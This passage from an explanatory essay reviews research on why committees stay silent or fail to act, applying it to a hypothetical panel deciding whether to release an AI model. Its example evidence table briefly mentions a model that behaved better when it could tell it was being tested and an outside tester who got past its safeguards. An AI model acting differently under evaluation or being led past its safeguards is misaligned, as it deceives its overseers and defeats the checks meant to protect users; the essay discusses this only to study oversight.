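| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
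| --- | --- |
| One participant alone | 18 of 24 people (75%) |
| One participant and two accomplices who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 people (10%) |
| Three real participants | At least one person in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The groups of three real participants are the most interesting because nobody in them was playing a role. If each member had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of these groups.

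Participants who had not reported the smoke generally told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two of them thought it was truth gas. Each had been unsure, had seen the others stay calm, and had settled on a harmless explanation, rather than hiding a clear belief that the building was burning. If the four doubters keep quiet for long enough, some of them may lose their doubts in the same way. People in a group could also have been leaving the smoke for someone else to report, and the experiment can't rule that out.

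The best field evidence comes from company boards. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for it, at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how much their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy. Those who did were less likely to raise their concerns, and their boards were less likely to change the strategy.

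The directors are experienced and have a legal duty to oversee their companies, so the study is more relevant to expert bodies than experiments with students are. But it is a survey, and directors of struggling companies may like to remember having had private concerns. The researchers also could not assign directors to silent or talkative boards.

Westphal and Bednar also found that friendships and similar backgrounds among the outside directors affected the level of pluralistic ignorance. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was most likely on boards with few friendships and large demographic differences. Janis's theory of groupthink predicts roughly the opposite, since it treats friendliness as a danger. The finding fits the student experiments in which members of the more cohesive teams held back less. A director who knows her colleagues well can presumably judge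 their reactions better, or ask them privately what they think.

### Fear and futility

Someone who thinks she is the only doubter has two reasons to keep quiet. Objecting might harm her, and it probably wouldn't change the decision. Researchers distinguish these motives when they study employee silence, in which workers withhold concerns from people who could act on them. In 2001, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos called silence from fear "quiescence" and silence from resignation "acquiescence".

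In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important problem with their bosses. They most often feared being seen as negative or as troublemakers, and damaging relationships they valued as a result. Some said instead that speaking up would have made no difference. Forty interviews are too few to establish how common each motive is in general, but they do show that both exist and that people fear more than outright punishment.

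Senior people have similar worries. In a paper on how boards communicate, the economist Malenko notes that even fully independent directors may be reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view, because of the chief executive's influence or concern for their own reputations. Speaking up can also harm the whole organisation. In the Denver group, Seawell's objection stopped the board from drifting into breaking the law, but the conflict that followed eventually led to the group's end.

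People who stay silent out of fear need a different remedy from those who think speaking is pointless. An anonymous channel makes speaking less risky, so it should help people who are afraid, but it does little for someone who has already raised three concerns and seen nothing happen. She might speak again if managers had to answer each concern in writing, but that wouldn't protect a colleague who fears for her job. If nobody uses a company's anonymous channel, the staff may have no concerns, may think that reporting them is pointless, or may not believe that the channel is anonymous.

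Pluralistic ignorance strengthens both motives. Four of the seven reviewers had doubts, but each expected to be nearly alone and so would have thought an objection more embarrassing and less useful than it really was. This may be part of why one ally helped Asch's participants so much.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose none of the seven reviewers has serious doubts and all are willing to speak. They could still approve a dangerous model if the evidence against it were divided among them.

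| Evidence | Points towards | Who knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model passed the company's standard tests | Release | All seven |
| The previous version caused no known harm | Release | All seven |
| Trial customers reported no problems | Release | All seven |
| The model behaved better when it could tell it was being tested | Holding back | Reviewer 1 |
| The standard tests did not cover its newest feature | Holding back | Reviewer 2 |
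| An outside tester got past its safeguards | Holding back | Reviewer 3 |
| The monitoring software misses one type of misuse | Holding back | Reviewer 4 |
| The trial customers had extra safeguards of their own | Holding back | Reviewer 5 |
| A competitor withdrew a similar model | Holding back | Reviewer 6 |
| The team that handles incidents is short of staff | Holding back | Reviewer 7 |

All seven reviewers know the same three facts in favour of release, and each knows a different fact against it. If all the facts carry equal weight, each reviewer sensibly favours release. Together, however, they know seven facts against and three in favour. In a secret ballot, all seven would sincerely vote for release, which is the wrong decision. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone.

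*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the standard experiment. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, while B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all the points. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the four members together had all eight. In some of these groups, every member also read all of B's good points but only one of B's bad points.

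When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the information was scattered among members, only 18% of 38 groups did, although the students knew that others in their group might have facts they lacked. If anything, discussion made things worse. In the version that favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, so in another version they gave half of each group descriptions that favoured B and the other half descriptions that favoured C. Only 12% of those groups chose A. All seven groups that correctly chose A from scattered information had, by chance, at least two members who already preferred it.

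A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites its main result, that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. If this figure is a ratio of odds, as is common in meta-analyses, a hidden profile would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 33%, not to the 10% you would get by dividing the rate by eight.

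Groups do sometimes succeed. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of strangers a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor, and 23 of 44 groups chose correctly, though it may have helped that they were told exactly one candidate was the most suitable. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups of students discussed a murder mystery. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it, 67% found the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed they could only make a judgement. Expert bodies are usually in the same position as the groups making a judgement, because nobody can tell them that their evidence is sufficient.

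Selfishness doesn't seem to be the main reason members keep quiet. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, payments gave all members the same goal, and most groups still chose the inferior option.

### Why shared facts get more airtime

The simplest explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of bringing up a fact she knows, a fact known to all seven has a 79% chance of coming up, because the chance that all seven omit it is 0.8⁷, or 21%. A fact known to one reviewer has a 20% chance. On average, the group would hear about 2.4 of the three reasons for release, which all seven reviewers know, and 1.4 of the seven reasons against, each known to only one.

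Stasser and Titus proposed a second cause: members argue for what they already prefer. In the example, every reviewer arrives in favour of release, so each is more likely to recall and mention the reassuring facts, and may see her one warning as a minor exception.

Repetition makes the imbalance larger. The National Communication Association notes that groups often keep repeating a shared fact. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for this repetition, even though it adds no evidence. People who mention facts that others already know also seem more credible, according to the National Communication Association, and so get more chances to speak. Listeners can confirm a familiar fact for themselves but have to take an unfamiliar one on trust.

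Bringing scattered facts into the discussion appears to help. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much *unshared* information the members discussed, not on how much they talked about what they all knew. A meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams that shared more information performed better. According to The Psychologist, it also found that teams gained particularly from sharing unique information when their discussions were highly structured.

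Groups of AI models also fail at hidden profiles, according to *Consilience* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 65 such problems. In a fair test, according to *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a model with all the facts should usually get the answer right, and models with only their own share should rarely do so. The failures suggest that a group can miss the answer even when no member fears for a career or friendship. However, the models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up human habits of discussion. Replacing the seven reviewers with seven AI models would not by itself solve the problem.

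### From students and strangers to experts

Most participants in these experiments were students who had never met. Members of an expert body are older, know more about the subject, and often work together for years.

Age and occupation seem to matter little for conformity. In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner repeated the Bern experiment with 201 members of the general public and found almost as much conformity as among students. Participants conformed more when the accomplices had smart clothes and prestigious jobs than when they had simple clothes and low-status jobs. In *Who influences lower-status individuals more*, Frey, Flache and colleagues point out that people follow both high-status groups and groups they belong to. A reviewer's colleagues often have high status and belong to her own group, so she may find it harder to disagree with them than a student does with strangers.

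Familiarity among members seems to help a group when facts are scattered among them. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a mystery to solve. When all members had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when some clues were unshared, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. The strangers had mostly added up their individual opinions, while the acquaintances had pooled their information. Together with the study of boards, this is a reason not to assume that experiments on strangers understate the problem.

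Some direct evidence on experts comes from a 1996 study in which James Larson and colleagues asked 24 hospital teams, each made up of a resident doctor, an intern and a medical student, to diagnose two hypothetical patients. Each member had watched a different version of a video interview with the patient. Like groups of students, the teams discussed more of the shared information than of the unshared, and brought up the shared information earlier. The residents, who led the teams, partly corrected for this by repeating unshared facts more and more as the discussion went on.

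Knowing who knows what also helps. In another murder-mystery study, from 1995, Stasser and two colleagues found that groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. Expert bodies have an advantage because members usually know one another's specialities, but this helps less with facts outside anyone's speciality. For example, nobody would think to ask the security reviewer whether the incident team was short of staff.

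It is hard to judge how often real committees face hidden profiles, because experimenters create them on purpose. Stasser and Titus described four ways information might be spread across a group, and in three of them the members would choose correctly just by following their initial preferences. Poor sharing does harm mainly when the facts known to only a few members support a different choice from the facts everyone knows. That may be fairly common in safety reviews, because routine test results go to everybody, while an odd result may reach only the person who ran the test. None of these experiments measured how common it is.

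## Diffusion of responsibility: the experiments and the arithmetic

A reviewer may be certain that a model is dangerous and still leave it to a colleague to object. She has noticed the warning sign and judged it serious, but has not decided that acting is up to her, which is the third of Latané and Darley's five steps. To study this step by itself, an experimenter needs an unmistakable emergency and bystanders who cannot see one another. Otherwise, people may do nothing because everyone else looks calm, as in the smoke-filled room.

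### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, met both conditions. They recruited 72 New York University students for a supposed group discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The other voices were recordings. The experimenter said he would not be listening, to spare the students embarrassment.

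The first speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. The recording stopped 125 seconds after that turn began. The student could hear that he was in serious trouble but could not find out what anyone else was doing to help.

The main comparison was among women who believed that they alone could hear him, or that one or four others could hear him too.

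| Other listeners she believed in | Participants | Went for help before his voice cut out | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were also listening. Almost all who went for help did so within the first three of the six minutes available.

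The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when time ran out. Students who believed others were listening said this hadn't affected them, but the results showed that it had. A committee member who is sure she isn't leaving things to her colleagues may therefore be wrong.

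Darley and Latané suggested that each listener felt less responsible for helping, expected less blame for not helping, and could assume that somebody else was already helping. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The third should matter less in a meeting, where everyone can hear that nobody has objected. It could matter a great deal between meetings, when a reviewer who has read a worrying log can easily assume that someone has already reported it.

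### The murder behind the research

The experiment was a response to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Darley and Latané repeated a newspaper report that 38 neighbours had watched the attack for more than half an hour and that none had phoned the police. The report was badly wrong. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) cites a 2007 article by Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins, who found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. One neighbour shouted at the attacker, who left and later returned. The second attack took place inside a building, where few people could have seen it. Another neighbour went to Genovese and held her as she was dying.

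The experiment doesn't depend on the newspaper story. In the story, a whole group failed to help, whereas Darley and Latané measured how often one person helped. Even if each member of a group is unreliable, it can still be likely that at least one of them will help.

### The chance that anyone acts

If *n* listeners decide independently and each has a probability *P* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote.

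A lone listener went for help 85% of the time before the man's voice cut out. With two listeners, each acting 62% of the time, the chance that he gets help is 1 − 0.38², or 86%. With five listeners, each acting 31% of the time, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. His chances are almost the same however many people are listening. Over the full six minutes, help would have been nearly certain with five listeners.

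But the larger group is slower to help. After 45 seconds, about half of the participants who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening.

The extra listeners also did not make the victim any safer. If five people each acted as readily as a lone listener, all five would fail to act in about one in 13,000 emergencies. At the rates Darley and Latané observed, all five would fail in about one in six. A company that appoints seven reviewers instead of one presumably hopes the extra reviewers will make it safer.

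The 84% figure is very rough because it is based on a rate of 31%, or four people out of 13. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 61%, which would put the chance of help from a group of five anywhere between 38% and 99%. Kopányi-Peuker points out that the experiment had no real groups, so we can only extrapolate from individuals.

A committee may do much worse than these figures suggest, because one objection may not be enough. A single listener could fetch help by walking down the corridor, but if the seven reviewers decide by majority, they need four votes to stop the release. Suppose each of the four doubters has a 31% chance of objecting, independently of the others. At least one objects 77% of the time, but all four object less than 1% of the time. This overstates the difficulty, since a first objection makes the second easier. Even so, the company would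 be much safer with one worried reviewer who could stop the release alone and had an 85% chance of doing so.

Committee members also see each other's silence, so their decisions aren't independent, and inaction can spread among them as it did in the smoke-filled room experiment.

Unlike the students, however, reviewers are appointed to look for danger and can talk to one another. Darley and Latané thought that communication among witnesses might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility.

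### Later experiments and real streets

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would lower a 75% chance of helping to about 61%. If two bystanders each had a 61% chance of helping and decided independently, at least one would help about 85% of the time. On these figures, a victim is more likely to get help with two bystanders than with one, even though each is less likely to act.

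The effect was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping risked physical harm. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with a supposed fellow participant. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

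*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) states that Fischer and colleagues' meta-analysis showed no bystander effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes a reversed one. Their own summary is more cautious. They report that the effect was weaker in dangerous situations generally and disappeared only in certain dangerous emergencies.

Their explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated and so help more. If that is right, the finding gives expert bodies little reassurance, because they usually learn of a danger from an ambiguous test result in a document. The meta-analysis also found that the effect is weaker among people who aren't strangers, which may help expert bodies.

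In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance videos of 219 real quarrels and fights in public places in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Helping included making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away and consoling a victim. At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts, and the average number of helpers was 3.8. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

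Older studies had found much less intervention. One that used official case files from the early 1980s found a rate of 10.8%, although such records probably miss much of what bystanders do. Philpot and colleagues define intervention generously, but their videos had no sound, so the researchers couldn't count anyone who only told the fighters to stop. They analysed whether anyone at a conflict helped, not what made each individual more or less likely to help, so the study doesn't test whether people help less when others are present than when alone.

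The videos are some evidence against treating bystanders as independent. An average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom 23% helped. If 16 people each decided independently, with a 23% chance of helping, nobody would step in in fewer than 2% of conflicts, but nobody did in 9% of those filmed. Some of those 9% probably had few onlookers or looked too trivial to need help. Bystanders may also have based their decisions on what others did.

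Philpot and colleagues cite Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, which found that larger groups were more likely to help when bystanders were separated but knew of each other's presence. An expert body would resemble those groups more closely if its members reported their concerns separately before meeting.

### How members divide responsibility

The idea that groups dilute responsibility is older than the seizure experiment. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, had male students solve problems for money. The students took greater risks after discussing the choice and agreeing on it as a group, which Bem and his colleagues attributed to diffusion of responsibility. Later research weakened that explanation by showing that discussion sometimes makes groups more cautious, which diluted responsibility does not explain.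 Discussion tends to push groups further in whichever direction their members already leaned.

In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (2002), Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco asked people directly how responsible they were for a group's result. They put 122 students into groups of two, four, six or eight to take a supposed test of group intelligence. The experimenters told some groups that they had scored in the top 10% and others in the bottom 20%, regardless of how they had actually done. Each student then divided 100 points of responsibility among the group's members, including themselves.

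| Group size | An equal share | Share members gave themselves | Own contribution, rated 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 51.8% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 27.6% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 17.8% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 13.0% | 3.6 |

The shares fall almost exactly in proportion to group size, but the method practically guarantees a fall, since eight people can't all take half of 100 points. The last column is more informative because a student could give everyone a 5. On that scale, only the eight-person groups differed significantly from the rest. Members of a group of six felt that they had contributed about as much as members of a pair, which suggests that responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink when more people share it.

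Forsyth and colleagues expected members to claim less responsibility after a failure than after a success, especially in larger groups, but they found no such pattern. In groups of four, members claimed more responsibility after failing (32% on average) than after succeeding (25%). Members who failed lost only a chance to enter a $50 raffle, though, and people may accept less blame when their jobs are at stake.

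Having a leader seemed to reduce how much responsibility students took. Those who named someone else as the group's leader took 19.6% of the responsibility, while the rest took 31.8%. Group size explains some of this gap, because members of pairs rarely described their partner as a leader and claimed about half the responsibility. In the groups of eight, no student named herself as leader.

The presence of an expert can have a similar effect. Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Schwartz and Clausen, in which bystanders were less likely to get involved if they thought someone with special training was present. Darley and Latané had found no such effect when one of the supposed listeners was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, but only five people took part in that version. If Schwartz and Clausen are right, the effect is a particular problem for expert bodies, where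 almost every question is some member's speciality. A reviewer with a worry about security may keep it to herself because the security specialist hasn't mentioned it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People can leave a task to others even when they feel fully responsible and are thinking clearly. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at a cost *c*. Everybody receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one person volunteers, and nothing otherwise.

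A person alone would always act, because *b* is larger than *c*. In a group, each person would rather someone else did. Kopányi-Peuker sets out the standard solution, which assumes that everyone acts with the same probability and that nobody could do better by changing their own. Let *q* be the probability that any one person does *not* act.

- Someone who acts receives *b* − *c* for certain.
- Someone who doesn't act receives *b* unless all the others also fail to act, so on average she gets *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹).
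- People will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good. Setting them equal gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.
- Each person therefore fails to act with probability *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that all *n* fail is *q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Group size | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
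| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very large | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

In this solution, larger groups are more likely to fail, despite having more people who could act. As the third step shows, the chance that all of *the others* fail to act has to equal *c*/*b*, here 20%, whatever the size of the group, or people would not be indifferent. The whole group fails only if the remaining person doesn't act either, and she is less likely to act in a larger group. *Let George Do It* connects the game with the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of something that benefits them all.

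The game also has solutions in which one particular person always acts and the rest never do. These work perfectly, but the group needs some way to settle who that person is.

Experiments support only half of the prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play for money in groups of two to 12. As the theory predicts, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But the theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer at all, and this happened less often as groups grew.

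An online statistics text, *Application*, reanalyses their data and uses a fitted model to estimate how often people volunteered at each group size. The estimates are 67%, 50%, 31%, 24% and 20%. One can use them to calculate how often nobody would volunteer and compare the result with Diekmann's formula. In the experiment, volunteering cost a quarter of what each player gained when someone volunteered.

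| Group size | Nobody volunteers, by the formula | Nobody volunteers, at the estimated rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 22% | 7% |

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes or have other motives. The formula predicts that each person in a group of 12 will volunteer only 12% of the time. A little randomness raises that rate, and with 12 people even a modest increase makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers. Some people may also enjoy volunteering.

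Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. Each of 648 people played once, in a group of three, 15, 39 or about 100, with a benefit of €10 and a volunteering cost of €5 or €8. When the cost was €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three and between 20% and 23% in the larger groups. Groups of three often failed, with no volunteer in a third of them at €5 and in more than half at €8. All 16 larger groups had a volunteer, although the formula predicts that about half or more would not. The prediction that failure grows with group size therefore looks wrong, although only four of those 16 groups had more than 15 members.

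These games last only a moment, but committee members can wait to see whether someone else speaks. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which each group of three had two minutes for one member to invest on behalf of all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, and in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came in the last moments. Waiting that long is risky on a committee with a fixed agenda, because the chair may close the meeting before the member speaks.

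The game assumes that everyone recognises the danger, that one volunteer is enough, and that *b* is larger than *c* for each individual. The last assumption may not hold for a reviewer. Objecting could embarrass her or damage her career, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. If she gives their safety little weight, she would stay quiet even if she were the only reviewer, so a smaller committee would not help.

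### When a vote seems not to matter

A member who votes for something she thinks is wrong can tell herself that it would have happened anyway. She is correct unless her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the group's decision.

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested the effect of this reasoning in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to accept money in exchange for the death of a mouse. In another, eight participants decided at the same time about eight mice, and all the mice died if even one person took the money. Significantly more people took the money in the groups. Falk and his colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment involving charity, and concluded that participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would change the outcome were a main reason.

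Someone in the group of eight could save the eight mice only if the other seven all refused the money. If each of them was equally likely to accept or refuse, that would happen one time in 128. Refusing would then save an average of 0.06 mice, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. A participant who cared only about consequences could therefore accept the money in the group and refuse it alone without caring any less about mice. The experiment shows that a rule can make a good person's refusal nearly useless, but it doesn't show that groups weaken people's morals.

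Majority voting is less extreme. Among seven reviewers, one vote decides the outcome when the other six split three to three. A doubter who thinks each colleague has a 20% chance of voting to hold the model back would expect such a split about 8% of the time, or 31% if she put the chance at 50%. Doubters who mistake their colleagues' silence for confidence will therefore underestimate how much their votes matter, though even an 8% chance of preventing a serious accident is usually worth an awkward conversation.

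### Giving one person the decision

If shared responsibility is the problem, an obvious remedy is to make one person responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that for a large class of procedures this is the only way to remove diffusion, as they define it, entirely.

Naumov and Tao define responsibility in terms of blame, not feelings. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion if it can end with two or more people responsible for the same outcome. For example, suppose the US Congress, which they treat as a single agent, passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible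 for the bill's failure and each can blame the other.

The theorem covers procedures in which people act one after another and know what has happened so far. Any such procedure that never allows diffusion of responsibility must be what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship. However the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one person alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. The others may influence who that person is. With only two people, one of them must hold this power from the start.

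The proof is long, but its main idea is fairly simple. Suppose one person can either choose "stop", which ends the process, or pass the decision to a second person, who can choose "stop" or "go". If the result is "go", both could have prevented it, so responsibility is diffused. To avoid this, the first person must only be able to choose who settles the outcome, not settle it herself.

The theorem doesn't apply to secret ballots, in which people choose at the same time. Naumov and Tao mention majority voting by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. But when seven reviewers vote this way, nobody is responsible for the result, because none of them can guarantee any result alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this lack of responsibility a responsibility gap in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*.

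Voting aloud and in turn can produce both problems. Suppose three reviewers vote first to stop the release, and the other four then vote for it. Each of the four could have stopped it, so all four are responsible. If all seven vote for release, no reviewer could have stopped it when her turn came, so by this definition nobody is responsible for a unanimous mistake. Most people would blame all seven, so the definition seems to leave out something important about blame.

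Jiang and Naumov's example of a gap is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can't spare the prisoner. But the board couldn't have saved the prisoner alone, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible in this sense. A safety panel would be in the board's position if stopping a release required both the panel's advice and the chief executive's agreement. Chief executives can usually stop a release without such advice, so they are responsible if they don't.

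The theorem doesn't show that a person with sole authority will use it well, or even that she will be more likely to act. In the seizure experiment, a lone listener was much more likely to act than any one member of a group, but the victim was about as likely to get help either way. One person also knows less than seven people do. If the reviewer with the final say were one of the three who had no doubts, she would release the model, though everyone would know who had decided.

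## Blame, defaults and the burden of proof

Silence and shared responsibility help explain why committees fail to act, but it isn't obvious that committees fail to act more often than individuals do. Few researchers have tested this directly, and the results are mixed.

### Do groups put off decisions?

White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues (2011), in *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?*, reanalysed two Dutch experiments in which people could hire one of three job candidates or none. The experimenters told participants to hire nobody only if they really thought no candidate was suitable. Each person decided alone and then again in a group of three. Of the 222 individuals, 12% chose to hire nobody, compared with 42% of the 74 groups.

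A single member who wanted to hire nobody often prevailed. In six groups, the other two members wanted the same candidate, but four of those groups hired nobody. Disagreement over candidates also led groups to defer. In 33 groups, each member initially favoured a different candidate, and 12 of these groups hired nobody, although no member had wanted that at the start. The experimenters had given members different facts, which made such three-way splits unusually common, so the 42% probably overstates how often ordinary groups defer.

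White and colleagues then ran their own experiment at a Swiss university's open day. In 174 groups, made up mostly of children, players chose boats to carry Ulysses home from Troy. They could also turn down all the boats on offer and wait for a new set. Groups did this 10.5% of the time and individuals 8.7%. The difference came entirely from games in which waiting did not lengthen the voyage, where groups waited 15.5% of the time and individuals 11.7%. When waiting added a day, groups waited 5.4% of the time and individuals 5.7%. The researchers calculated that the best strategy was to wait far more often than either groups or individuals did.

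Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested the common belief that committees decide slowly, which Blinder had shared after serving on the FOMC as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. In their first experiment, students watched a computer draw balls from an urn that began half red and half blue. At an unannounced point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which colour had increased. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for each draw after the change. On average, groups of five answered 6.60 draws after the change and individuals 6.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups were right more often, 89% of the time compared with 84% for individuals.

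In the second experiment, students set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups responded to a shock after 2.30 periods and individuals after 2.45, which again was not a reliable difference. Requiring unanimity didn't slow the groups in the first experiment either.

Blinder and Morgan measured how much evidence people needed before deciding, not how long they took. They are quite certain that groups took more time, which would matter to a committee with a deadline. Their students also had little reason to fear blame, since everyone in a group received the same score, and they could see that they lost points by delaying. Together, the two studies suggest that groups put off decisions mainly when waiting seems to have no downside for them. It often seems that way to expert bodies, because other people suffer the consequences of the delay.

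A reviewer who objects to a release is interfering with someone else's plan, which groups seem more reluctant to do than individuals. In experiments reported in *Paternalism in Groups* (2023), individuals restricted another person's choices 51% of the time and groups 26%. The groups intervened less than their members' preferences predicted.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Individuals also show some of this reluctance to act. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the pair had published in 1990, in which participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would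 still vaccinate their own child.

Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 children would improve the child's chances. Most people set their limit well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this group was about 5. Some would accept no risk at all from the vaccine. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave her child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000.

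Ritov and Baron report in *Reluctance to vaccinate* that the reluctance fell sharply when they said the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu. It grew when some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same.

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions* disputes this interpretation, arguing that such studies have not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias. The second objection is partly persuasive, because a parent may expect to feel much worse about a death she caused than about one she failed to prevent, and may reasonably care about that. It is less persuasive for an expert body, whose job is to protect other people rather than its members' peace of mind.

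Baron and Ritov also asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended up with the same result. One had switched shares, while the other had considered switching and decided against it. When the alternative would have paid more, 68% of the students thought the investor who hadn't switched would feel better. People seem to expect more regret from a mistake made by acting, such as a reviewer's decision to stop a harmless model.

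A preference for inaction, or omission bias, can conflict with a preference for the existing state of affairs. In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which change would come unless somebody acted, and people still preferred not to act. Omission bias therefore tends to favour whatever happens by default, even when that is something new, such as the release of an untested model.

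### Decisions that protect the decider

In *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about what they call defensive decisions. A manager decides defensively when she believes one option is best for her organisation but picks another to protect herself. On average, the managers described 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions of the past year as defensive. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

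One manager was fairly confident that a senior colleague would do serious damage if he stayed on the team, but kept him anyway. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Managers were avoiding conflict in 35% of the examples they gave, including this one, and giving in to pressure from superiors in another 19%.

These figures are rough. Bosses passed the invitation to their subordinates, and bosses who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. The researchers think that this and people's reluctance to admit such decisions make the estimate conservative. But their question began by stating that such decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged people to report them.

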